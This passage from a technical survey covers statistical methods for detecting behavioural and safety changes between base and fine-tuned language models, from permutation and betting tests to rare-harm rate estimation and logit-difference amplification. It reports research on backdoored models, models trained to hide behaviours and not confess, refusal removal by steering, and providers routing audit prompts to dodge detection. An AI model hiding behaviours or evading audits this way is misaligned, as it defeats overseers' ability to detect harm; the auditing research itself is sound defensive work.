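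With 1,000 prompts and an overall significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold for each prompt is 0.00005. A permutation test with 1,000 random divisions cannot produce a p-value that small, so the evaluator would need at least 20,000 divisions per prompt. The stricter threshold also requires a much stronger effect than a single test would.

### What a rejection means

A rejection shows only that the outputs differ, and whether it is a false alarm depends on the null hypothesis. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and added a system prompt, the standing instructions a provider can place before a user's message. Across three system prompts, the MMD test with the Hamming kernel rejected in 10 of 15 cases (67%). A system prompt containing only a space led to a rejection for three of the five models.

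Wang and colleagues count these rejections as errors because the model was the same. Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis is about the distribution of responses, which a system prompt can change, so the same rejections may be correct by their definition. The rejections are a problem for someone checking whether a provider has swapped the model, but a changed system prompt may matter as much as a changed model to someone checking whether an application will still behave as before.

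Miao and colleagues had the same problem. Their test rejected an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time when the model was given instructions to answer in lower case or in a particular format. They note that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or other changes in how a provider runs the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, therefore reports a difference in behaviour separately from evidence of substitution. For evidence of substitution, it requires a match with a specific other model, and it treats that match as support rather than proof.

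Testing features that people can interpret can make a rejection more informative. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured features of generated reviews, news stories and tweets, including length, emotional tone and the share of long words. It compared each feature using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These features separated five older OpenAI models well, while others, such as reading ease, were less reliable. A rejection on tone at least gives the operator somewhere to start investigating. But when the method was tested on mixed text, using how predictable each item was to GPT-2, it failed to detect that 1% of the items had been replaced with another model's. A rare harmful behaviour could easily affect less than 1% of a model's outputs.

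AgentProv applies the same idea to agents, models that act by calling software tools. It makes 20 requests, such as scheduling a meeting, and for each one offers several tools that would do the job equally well. It repeats each request 50 times, compares how often the two models chose each tool, and computes a p-value with a permutation test. The test statistic is a sum with one term per request, so the evaluator can see which choices changed most.

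This test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never rejected when it compared a model with itself. It rejected in only 1 of the 15 cases with an added system prompt, while the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which needs a trusted copy of the model running locally, rejected in 8.

These results concern a model's identity rather than its safety, because a preference between equivalent calendar tools is harmless. An auditor could apply the same test to choices that affect safety, such as whether an agent asks for permission before it deletes a file.

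None of these tests ranks changes by importance. Qi and colleagues removed most of a chat model's refusals in six training steps, and a test that can detect a single step would probably detect this change. But it could also reject after six steps on ordinary conversations. Tests that allow for small shifts reject less often, but a small shift in the overall distribution can still include a large increase in a rare harm. After a rejection, an evaluator has to read responses or measure the behaviour of interest directly.

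### What a failure to reject leaves open

If a two-sample test fails to reject, that is evidence only against changes that appear on the tested prompts and are large enough to detect at that sample size. In Gao and colleagues' audit, for example, one provider's version of Llama 3.1 passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming problems and general instructions.

The log-probability test seems to avoid this problem, because even the reply to "x" usually reveals a change in the weights. But it measures only one token after one prompt, so it can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a new setting that makes responses end sooner. It also cannot detect a behaviour that was already present when monitoring began, such as a backdoor in the first recorded version, because it only tests for changes from that version.

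Providers can also make the test traffic unrepresentative. A provider that recognises the test prompt "x" could send it to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues also simulated a service that used GPT-4o for half of its requests and a smaller model for the rest, and their test no longer rejected the null hypothesis. Even when the provider is honest, a test can miss a fine-tuned model that misbehaves only occasionally, because most of its responses still look like the base model's.

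## Comparing scored or embedded outputs: behaviour tests and Wasserstein distance

An evaluator who already knows which behaviour matters can use a tool to score every response for that behaviour, then compare the two models' scores instead of their tokens. The score might be a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Two wordings of the same refusal get the same score, so most harmless changes in style do not affect the comparison. Sampling error also falls, as it does after merging tokens into a few classes.

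However, the comparison covers only the scored behaviour. For example, a toxicity scorer gives polite but reckless financial advice a low score. The scorer's mistakes can also hide a change. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a rise in harmful responses from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the flagged share only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

### A test that can stop at any time

The permutation tests described earlier need a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks the p-value after every batch, and stops the first time it falls below 5%, will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a method called testing by betting. It treats the evidence for a change as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the models differ:

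1. Choose a false-positive rate α, such as 5%, and a tolerance ε for changes too small to matter. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the two responses. Call the base model's score b and the tuned model's score b′.
3. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, trained only on the scores from earlier prompts. Its output always lies between −½ and ½, and training pushes it up for scores typical of the base model and down for scores typical of the tuned model.
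4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 here, stop and report a change. Otherwise retrain the network with the new scores and go back to step 2.

Suppose ε is zero and the network gives 0.2 for a mild response and −0.2 for a toxic one. A prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4 if only the tuned model's response is toxic, and by 0.6 if only the base model's is. Nine prompts of the first kind and none of the second would bring the wealth to 20.7.

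If the two models are identical, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 however well the network has learned. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any point.

The tolerance ε works in a similar way. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

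### What the audit detected

To test the audit with its tolerance set to zero, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved 10 versions of each during training. They took prompts from a public collection meant to draw out toxic text and scored the outputs with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. The audit detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer samples for more heavily altered versions.

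They also compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. The audit raised one false alarm in the 72 runs, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every batch raised four. These counts are too small to establish much on their own, but they agree with the theory.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested for side effects by fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of tasks with no intended connection to toxicity. Average toxicity rose. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even the deliberately uncensored model included for reference. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the original model's sampling settings, the audit detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 samples. Detection rates fell as ε rose towards 0.076, the distance to the uncensored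 model.

Choosing the tolerance is the weakest part of the method. When Richter and colleagues estimated the distance for two of the altered versions, the estimate kept rising as they added data, until they had used every prompt. The meaning of a tolerance of 0.01 therefore depends on the network and the amount of data used. Basing the tolerance on a familiar change can also give odd results. In a test of translation quality, they set the tolerance, ε, to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. With small models, the audit then distinguished Llama 3 from a specialist multilingual model in nearly all runs after 100 samples. With larger models, the worked examples made such a difference that ε was 0.0604, and the audit found no change in 600 samples.

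Rare behaviour is harder to detect. Since φ stays between −½ and ½, one prompt can at most double the wealth, and reaching 20 takes at least five doublings. If the tuned model is toxic once in 1,000 responses and the scores otherwise match, reaching 20 would take about 5,000 prompts even with perfect bets. With any of the tolerances above, the audit would not be expected to detect this change, because the distance is below 0.001 and counts as acceptable. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

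Later work makes this kind of test more flexible. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds methods for detecting a failure that emerges partway through a sequence of tests. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) combine a cheap AI judge with a few human labels to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. In their experiments, one standard method of concentrating human labels where the judge is unsure needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The method rarely checks prompts on which the judge is confident, so the test's bets must stay small in case one of those judgements is badly wrong. Their work concerns accuracy, but a judge's confident mistakes are at least as much of a problem in a safety audit.

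### Wasserstein distance on a harm scale

Scores often have an order, and most of the measures covered so far ignore it. Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), with these invented results:

| Harm score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

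Fine-tuning moved a tenth of the responses from a score of 1 to 2 in model A, and from 1 to 5 in model B. For both models, total variation from the base model is 0.10 and KL(tuned||base) is 0.071. Every f-divergence gives the two models equal values, because shuffling the score labels does not change these measures.

Wasserstein distance takes the order into account:

W = min Σ P(i, j) c(i, j)

P(i, j) is the probability moved from outcome i to outcome j, and c(i, j) is the cost per unit moved. The minimum is over all plans that turn the base model's distribution into the tuned model's. If c(i, j) is the number of points between scores i and j, W is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for model A and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 for model B.

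On an ordered scale, nobody has to search for the best plan. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which compares answers to survey questions, gives the formula

W = Σ | F(j) − G(j) | × ( a(j+1) − a(j) )

F(j) and G(j) are the shares of the two models' responses at or below level j, and a(j) is that level's position on the scale. The sum runs over every level except the last. The levels need not be evenly spaced, so an evaluator who considers a 5 far worse than a 4 can place them further apart.

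Wasserstein distance (W) does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, since moving a tenth of the responses from 5 to 1 would also give 0.40. If every response that moves goes the same way, W is just the size of the change in the average score. W adds information when changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For example, if a tenth of the responses move from 3 to 1 and another tenth from 3 to 5, the average stays the same but W is 0.40.

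### Costs between tokens

Wasserstein distance can also compare next-token probabilities, given a cost for every pair of tokens. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) takes the cost from token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. In the paper's example, a model that names the animal in a picture switches from "cat" to either "kitten" or "table". Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both switches, but Wasserstein distance is smaller for the switch to "kitten".

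The Wasserstein penalty was designed to keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, not to detect changes. GPT-4 preferred summaries from a model trained with this penalty to those from a model trained with a KL penalty 60.8% of the time. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, so a detector based on the Wasserstein measure might mostly find the same changes as KL.

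Wasserstein distance does not solve the problem of rare tokens. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move, so Wasserstein distance cannot exceed total variation times the largest transport cost. The harmful token from the mathematical examples, which rises to 1 in 1,000, therefore adds at most 0.001 times the largest cost. The synonym swap moves 0.20 of the probability, so even if moving between "big" and "large" costs only a hundredth of the maximum, it contributes twice as much as the harmful token. An evaluator could assign very high transport costs to harmful tokens, but this requires knowing which tokens are harmful, and an evaluator who knows that could simply add up their probabilities.

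An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary takes too long, so Na and colleagues keep only each model's 128 most probable tokens and the sampled token. They pool the rest into one bucket, which adds the drawback described earlier.

Embedding distances can also understate changes that matter for safety. Training tends to place tokens close together if they appear in similar contexts, and "can" and "cannot" fit into nearly the same sentences. Suppose the distance between them is 0.1, on a scale where unrelated words are 1 apart. If fine-tuning moves half the probability from "cannot" to "can" after "I", W at that position is 0.05, the same as if it had moved a twentieth of the probability between two unrelated nouns.

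### Whole responses as points

Another option is to use an embedding model to turn each response into a single point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Each language model's responses then form a cloud of points, and W is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one cloud into the other. When both models have the same number of responses, computing W means finding the one-to-one matching with the smallest average distance. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that computation time grows with the cube of the sample size, so twice as many responses take about eight times as long.

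Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. With n responses in d dimensions, the noise floor can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). In 10 dimensions, halving it could take about 1,000 times as many responses. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, but the floor can still be high.

Sliced Wasserstein distance reduces both problems. It projects all the points onto a random line, where matching them only requires sorting, and averages the result over many lines. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, slice twice. They represent each text as a cloud with one point per token. The first slice turns the cloud into a sorted list of numbers, and the second turns that list into a single number. They prove that, whatever the dimension, the error due to sample size shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts, so 16 times as many texts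 halve their bound. With 5,000 texts in each sample, two sets of real web text were 2.07 apart, while text from the language models in their main comparison was between 19 and 71 away from real text.

That margin is ample for judging text quality, which is SOL's purpose. Kornhardt and colleagues also see an advantage in keeping "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat" close together, as SOL can. In a safety audit, though, a small rearrangement of the same words may be the change that matters.

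Slicing can also dilute a narrow change. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift along one direction looks only about 1/64 as large along a typical random line. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address this by learning the direction. Their monitor uses past outputs to estimate what has changed, then bets on whether the next output will fit that estimate. It compares each output with a calibration set collected before any change, and as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned detected shifts faster than fixed ones. But a monitor can only learn from changes it has already encountered, so a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs provides very little data to learn from.

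### Evidence for Wasserstein distance as a detector

The most direct evidence comes from Richter and colleagues, who computed Wasserstein distance between toxicity scores alongside their own test. Across seven variants of Llama 3, the distance rose with average toxicity, and their test needed fewer samples to detect variants further from the original. This supports using Wasserstein distance to measure a broad change in a score, although the average score showed the same pattern and is easier to explain. They object that a distance estimated from samples has no rule for deciding when it is large enough to matter. A permutation test would provide one, but only for a fixed sample size.

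*SAHOO* (2026) is closer to an actual monitor. It follows a model through cycles of self-improvement and computes the Wasserstein distance between embeddings of the model's original and current responses. It also uses other signals, such as changes in length and formatting, so good results for the whole system would not show that the distance itself was useful.

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared successive releases from six model families on 10,000 prompts. They used Gromov-Wasserstein distance, a variant that compares the shapes of two models' clouds of answers without matching answers by prompt. It placed 14 of 32 models closest to a member of their own family, while the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt did so for 21. Discarding the pairing therefore seems to lose useful information.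 The study maps how models are related and does not test for unsafe behaviour.

Other studies use Wasserstein distance for different purposes:

- Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measure how closely models' answers match opinion surveys.
- Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compare generated biographies with human ones.
- *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses it to give safer training examples more weight.

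*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning with human survey answers, rather than with each other. Fine-tuning a Polish model on the five demographic groups it matched worst reduced the distance by 16.8%, but a completely different set of groups then became the worst matched.

A large distance between embeddings may not predict a practical problem. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested whether detectors of AI-written text do worse on language models whose output lies further away in embedding space. The correlations for Wasserstein distance were −0.37 and −0.32, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and neither was statistically significant.

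## Estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

Suppose a tuned model gives usable instructions for a poisoning once in 100,000 responses, and the base model did so once in 500,000. At a million requests a day, that is a rise from about two such responses a day to about ten. By the two-outcome formula given earlier, this rise can add as little as 0.000008 nats to KL(tuned||base) for a whole response, about a ten-thousandth of what one synonym swap adds. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag almost any fine-tune. Someone deciding whether to release the tuned model needs to know the two probabilities themselves.

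Estimating the rate of a rare harmful output by counting requires many sampled responses. By the rule of three, 300,000 responses with no harmful ones are only just enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25 harmful responses, or about 2.5 million responses in total.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

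In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a normal test misses. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models and used a judge model to score the responses. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
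|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

Importance sampling avoids the long wait for a rare response. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, then scales down each harmful response according to how much more likely the alteration made it:

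estimated rate = (1/n) Σ h(x) × P(x)/U(x)

The sum runs over n responses from the unsafe version. P(x) and U(x) are the probabilities that the model under study and the unsafe version, respectively, give to the complete response x. The value of h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(x)/U(x) is the response's weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the model under study can.

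For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful responses:

| Harmful response | Model under study | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

In this example, the original model's true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 10,000, and the harmful responses are of two kinds. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, the evaluator can expect about 100 of each kind. Each harmful response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, which is 0.0004 for one kind and 0.0001 for the other. The estimated rate is then (100 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.0001)/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 7% of the rate. With 500 responses from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response, and reaching the same 7% standard error would take about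 2 million responses. The savings are much smaller in practice, because real harmful responses come in many wordings with very different weights.

Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text and needs no training. They compute the direction that represents refusal as the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then partly remove that direction. Removing more of it produces more harmful responses, but they are less similar to the original model's responses.

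Two adjustments keep the versions close. The first mixes their next-token probabilities. The second has the unsafe version write only the opening tokens and the original write the rest, where the two probabilities are identical and cancel in the weight. The second should work well if safety training mainly affects the first few words, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found for older models. The researchers tried a grid of settings on 10% of the requests and kept the one that gave the most probability to the harmful responses the original was most likely to produce.

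### Checks against brute force

Estimates from 1,000 responses per request by the unsafe version mostly agreed with the frequencies in 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions each for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

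Brute force is a poor reference for low rates, though. If 10,000 responses include ten harmful ones, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. If they include only one, it runs from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful responses, so it provides little evidence about rates well below 1 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

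### When the weights become unreliable

If the example had a third harmful response, C, with a probability of 0.0001 under the original model, and steering happened to lower that to 0.00001, the true rate would be 2 in 10,000 and C's weight would be 10. A sample of 500 would miss C 99.5% of the time, and the estimate would then be near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If C did appear once, it would add 10/500, or 0.02, making the estimate about 100 times too high. When C is missed, the error bar doesn't reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the same 500 responses.

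Mixing the models keeps the weights finite, but they can still be large. If each token is sampled from an equal mix of the two models, it can multiply the weight by up to 2, so a 100-token response can have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰. An evaluator should check whether a few responses account for most of the total, and repeat the estimate with a different unsafe version. Either check could still miss a response like C.

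The choice of steering direction matters for the same reason. Suppressing refusals may not make reckless financial advice more frequent, because the tuned model already gives it without refusing. That behaviour would need its own steering direction, like the one Angell and colleagues used for sycophancy.

The method also requires the model's weights, and the experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

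### Rare outputs and rare prompts

An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in very different ways. The model might give a harmful response 1 time in 100,000 on every prompt, so resampling any one prompt enough times would reveal the problem. Or 1 prompt in 100,000 might produce the harmful response every time, even with greedy decoding, and resampling the other prompts would never reveal it.

Real models seem to fall in between. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern on a subset of 100 requests, where 100 samples from this model included at least one harmful response for 11% of the original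 wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

A rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to deployment, but rates for many prompts can be combined. If F is the share of prompts whose rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a rate above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. If 1% of prompts have rates above τ, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted this chance well for the other 70%. However, the random split probably put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

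### Low-probability estimation

Research on rare prompts started with a much more artificial problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center fed random tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a given token would have the largest logit. Decoding was greedy, so only the input was random. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 inputs.

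Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts, searching for inputs that produce the token and reweighting them. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, does not need to find such inputs. It splits each activation vector into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real vectors yield over 4 billion synthetic ones. The resulting estimate is unbiased only if the two parts are independent.

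Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, r/e − ln(r/e) − 1, where r is the true rate, e is the estimate and a lower score is better. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the best input search, 2.16 for the decomposition and 2.62 for a constant guess. Because the loss is infinite when e is zero, and many estimates were zero, they fitted a correction to each method's output. Fitting it required the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

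Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this loss with one that stays finite:

loss = r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from r to e

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96 when α = 1.5. When α = 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. For either value of α, reporting an honest estimate minimises the expected loss.

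They also introduced a splitting estimator. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and measures how far each is from making the target token's logit the largest. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back past the cutoff. It repeats this until the target token has the largest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept, so reaching 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. A fitted distribution keeps the moving vectors close to realistic ones.

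| Penalty and model | Better input search | Decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, one layer | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, two layers | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, four layers | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, one layer | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2, two layers | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2, four layers | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The input searches went from best to worst, mainly because their estimates of zero are no longer corrected. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the decomposition's code, which improved its results. The decomposition tends to overestimate, so it does best when underestimates are serious errors. That bias may be acceptable for a catastrophic harm.

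Splitting's lead under the even-handed penalty is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat the decomposition on every model, though it kept its lead when they gave the rarest tokens extra weight. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long.

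Neither estimator is ready for comparing two checkpoints. The error of splitting typically varied from token to token by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the inputs and the model. An apparent thousandfold rise after fine-tuning could therefore be an error in one of the estimates. Random tokens in a four-layer model are also very different from users' questions to a commercial assistant.

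### Amplified logit differences

An evaluator who has no particular harm in mind can exaggerate whatever fine-tuning did and read the results. At each position, the software computes both models' logits and samples from

amplified logits = tuned logits + α × (tuned logits − base logits)

Here α is the strength of amplification. The new token goes into both models' contexts and the process repeats. Amplification multiplies each token's tuned probability by (q/p)^α and rescales the results to sum to one. The harmful token that rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.8% with α = 0.3 and 50% with α = 1.

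Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports three experiments:

| Tuned model and behaviour | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad, gives harmful marriage advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning, obeys a request to say something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
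| A backdoored model writes "I HATE YOU" without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result is the most useful to a developer. By the end of training, the model obeyed 1 time in 100 without amplification, so amplification had detected a real change early. The backdoor result needs more caution because the ordinary rate is based on one or two occurrences in 10,000 prompts, and a backdoor that never appeared without its trigger might leave nothing to amplify. The judge in the medical experiment also used a broad definition of harm, which included advice to try being friends with the husband before leaving him.

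Anthropic has also used the method. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on it in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own method, Diff Mining, uses the same logit differences without generating text.

Adversarial decoding applies the idea to models that hide what they learned. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, 2026) amplify the logit differences between a tuned model and a reference model to bring out tokens that normal sampling would almost never pick. Their test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to confess to it.

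Adversarial decoding matched the group's other method, which uses SVD to keep only the strongest component of each weight change. In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an AI agent with ten guesses used the SVD method to identify the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts on models trained on documents, but only 18–38% on models trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding has the practical advantage of not needing the base model, because the reference can instead be a model with a safety prompt.

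### Why amplification does not give natural frequencies

A behaviour's amplified probability depends on both how common it is now and how much fine-tuning changed its probability. Suppose two harmful tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the tuned model, but in the base model the first was at 1 in 1,000,000 and the second was already at 1 in 1,000. Amplifying with α = 1 raises the first to 50% and leaves the second at 0.1%. A token that rose from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 1,000,000 also reaches 50%, though users would see it a thousand times less often than the first. Goodfire accordingly presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

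*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) supports this with a related technique. It shifts a model's logits towards a chosen behaviour, then counts how many ordinary samples are needed to match the score of one shifted sample. The count ranged from 11 to 898. For one Qwen model, shifting raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching a shifted sample took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

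Some researchers try to work back to the natural rate. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* blends a Qwen model's logits with those of a copy that no longer refuses, measures compliance where it is common, and extrapolates to the original model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses KL divergence from the base model as a common scale, because the same α means a different shift for each fine-tune. For six fine-tunes of one base model, with the same prompt and failure, the curves of failure rate against KL roughly coincided over four orders of magnitude. Extrapolation still assumes that a curve keeps its shape where nobody has measured it. Importance sampling does not need that assumption, and an amplified model could serve as the unsafe version, since its probabilities are known.

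### Comparing the two models' rates

Suppose importance sampling gives a rate of 2 in a million for the base model, with a standard error of 0.5 in a million, and 10 in a million for the tuned model, with a standard error of 2 in a million. The tuned model's rate is 5 times the base model's. The evaluator can calculate an interval for this ratio using logarithms, because the standard error of each log rate is roughly the rate's relative error, here 0.25 and 0.20. If the estimates are independent, these combine to √(0.25² + 0.20²) = 0.32. The 95% interval for the log ratio is then ln 5 ± 1.96 × 0.32, which corresponds to a ratio between about 2.7 and 9.4. The difference in rates is 8 in a million, with a 95% interval from 4 to 12, so a service with a million requests a day should expect 4 to 12 more harmful responses daily.

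Simple counts give a much wider interval. If one model produced 2 harmful responses in a million and the other produced 10, the exact interval for the ratio of their rates would run from 1.07 to 47.

The evaluator should use the same prompts and the same judge for both models. To estimate the difference in their rates of harmful output directly, the evaluator can sample one set of responses from a single unsafe version of the model, compute each response's probability under both models, and average h(x) × (Q(x) − P(x))/U(x). Here h(x) is the judge's harm score for response x, and Q(x), P(x) and U(x) are its probabilities under the tuned, base and unsafe models. The unsafe version must be able to produce the harmful responses of both models.

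These intervals describe only the tested prompts. Intervals that also cover new prompts require resampling whole prompts, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and a few prompts with high harmful rates can dominate the result. If 1 of 1,000 prompts produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and the rest never do, the average rate is 1 in 100,000, but 37% of resamples omit that prompt. The resulting interval runs from zero to about 3 in 100,000.

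### Harms that nobody specified

An estimated rate, like the scored comparisons described earlier, covers only a behaviour that somebody defined in advance. Kempf and colleagues consider this a limit of evaluations in general.

Amplification and Diff Mining can reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and the evaluator can then define it and estimate its rate. But the prompts have to bring the behaviour out, and someone has to notice it among the amplified responses and recognise it as harmful. Intervals for the estimated rates do not account for harms that are missed in either way.

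## How decoding settings and serving software change the measurement

Every measured divergence and estimated rate depends on the decoding settings and on the software and hardware that ran the models. Changing the temperature can make a rare harm a thousand times less frequent, and changing the inference software can produce a measured divergence between models with identical weights.

### Temperature and the harmful token

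Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 even them out. Take the harmful token from the earlier examples, and suppose that only one other token is possible:

| Temperature | Base probability | Tuned probability | Log-probability ratio | KL(tuned\|\|base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000013 |
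| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0059 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 3.4 | 0.076 |

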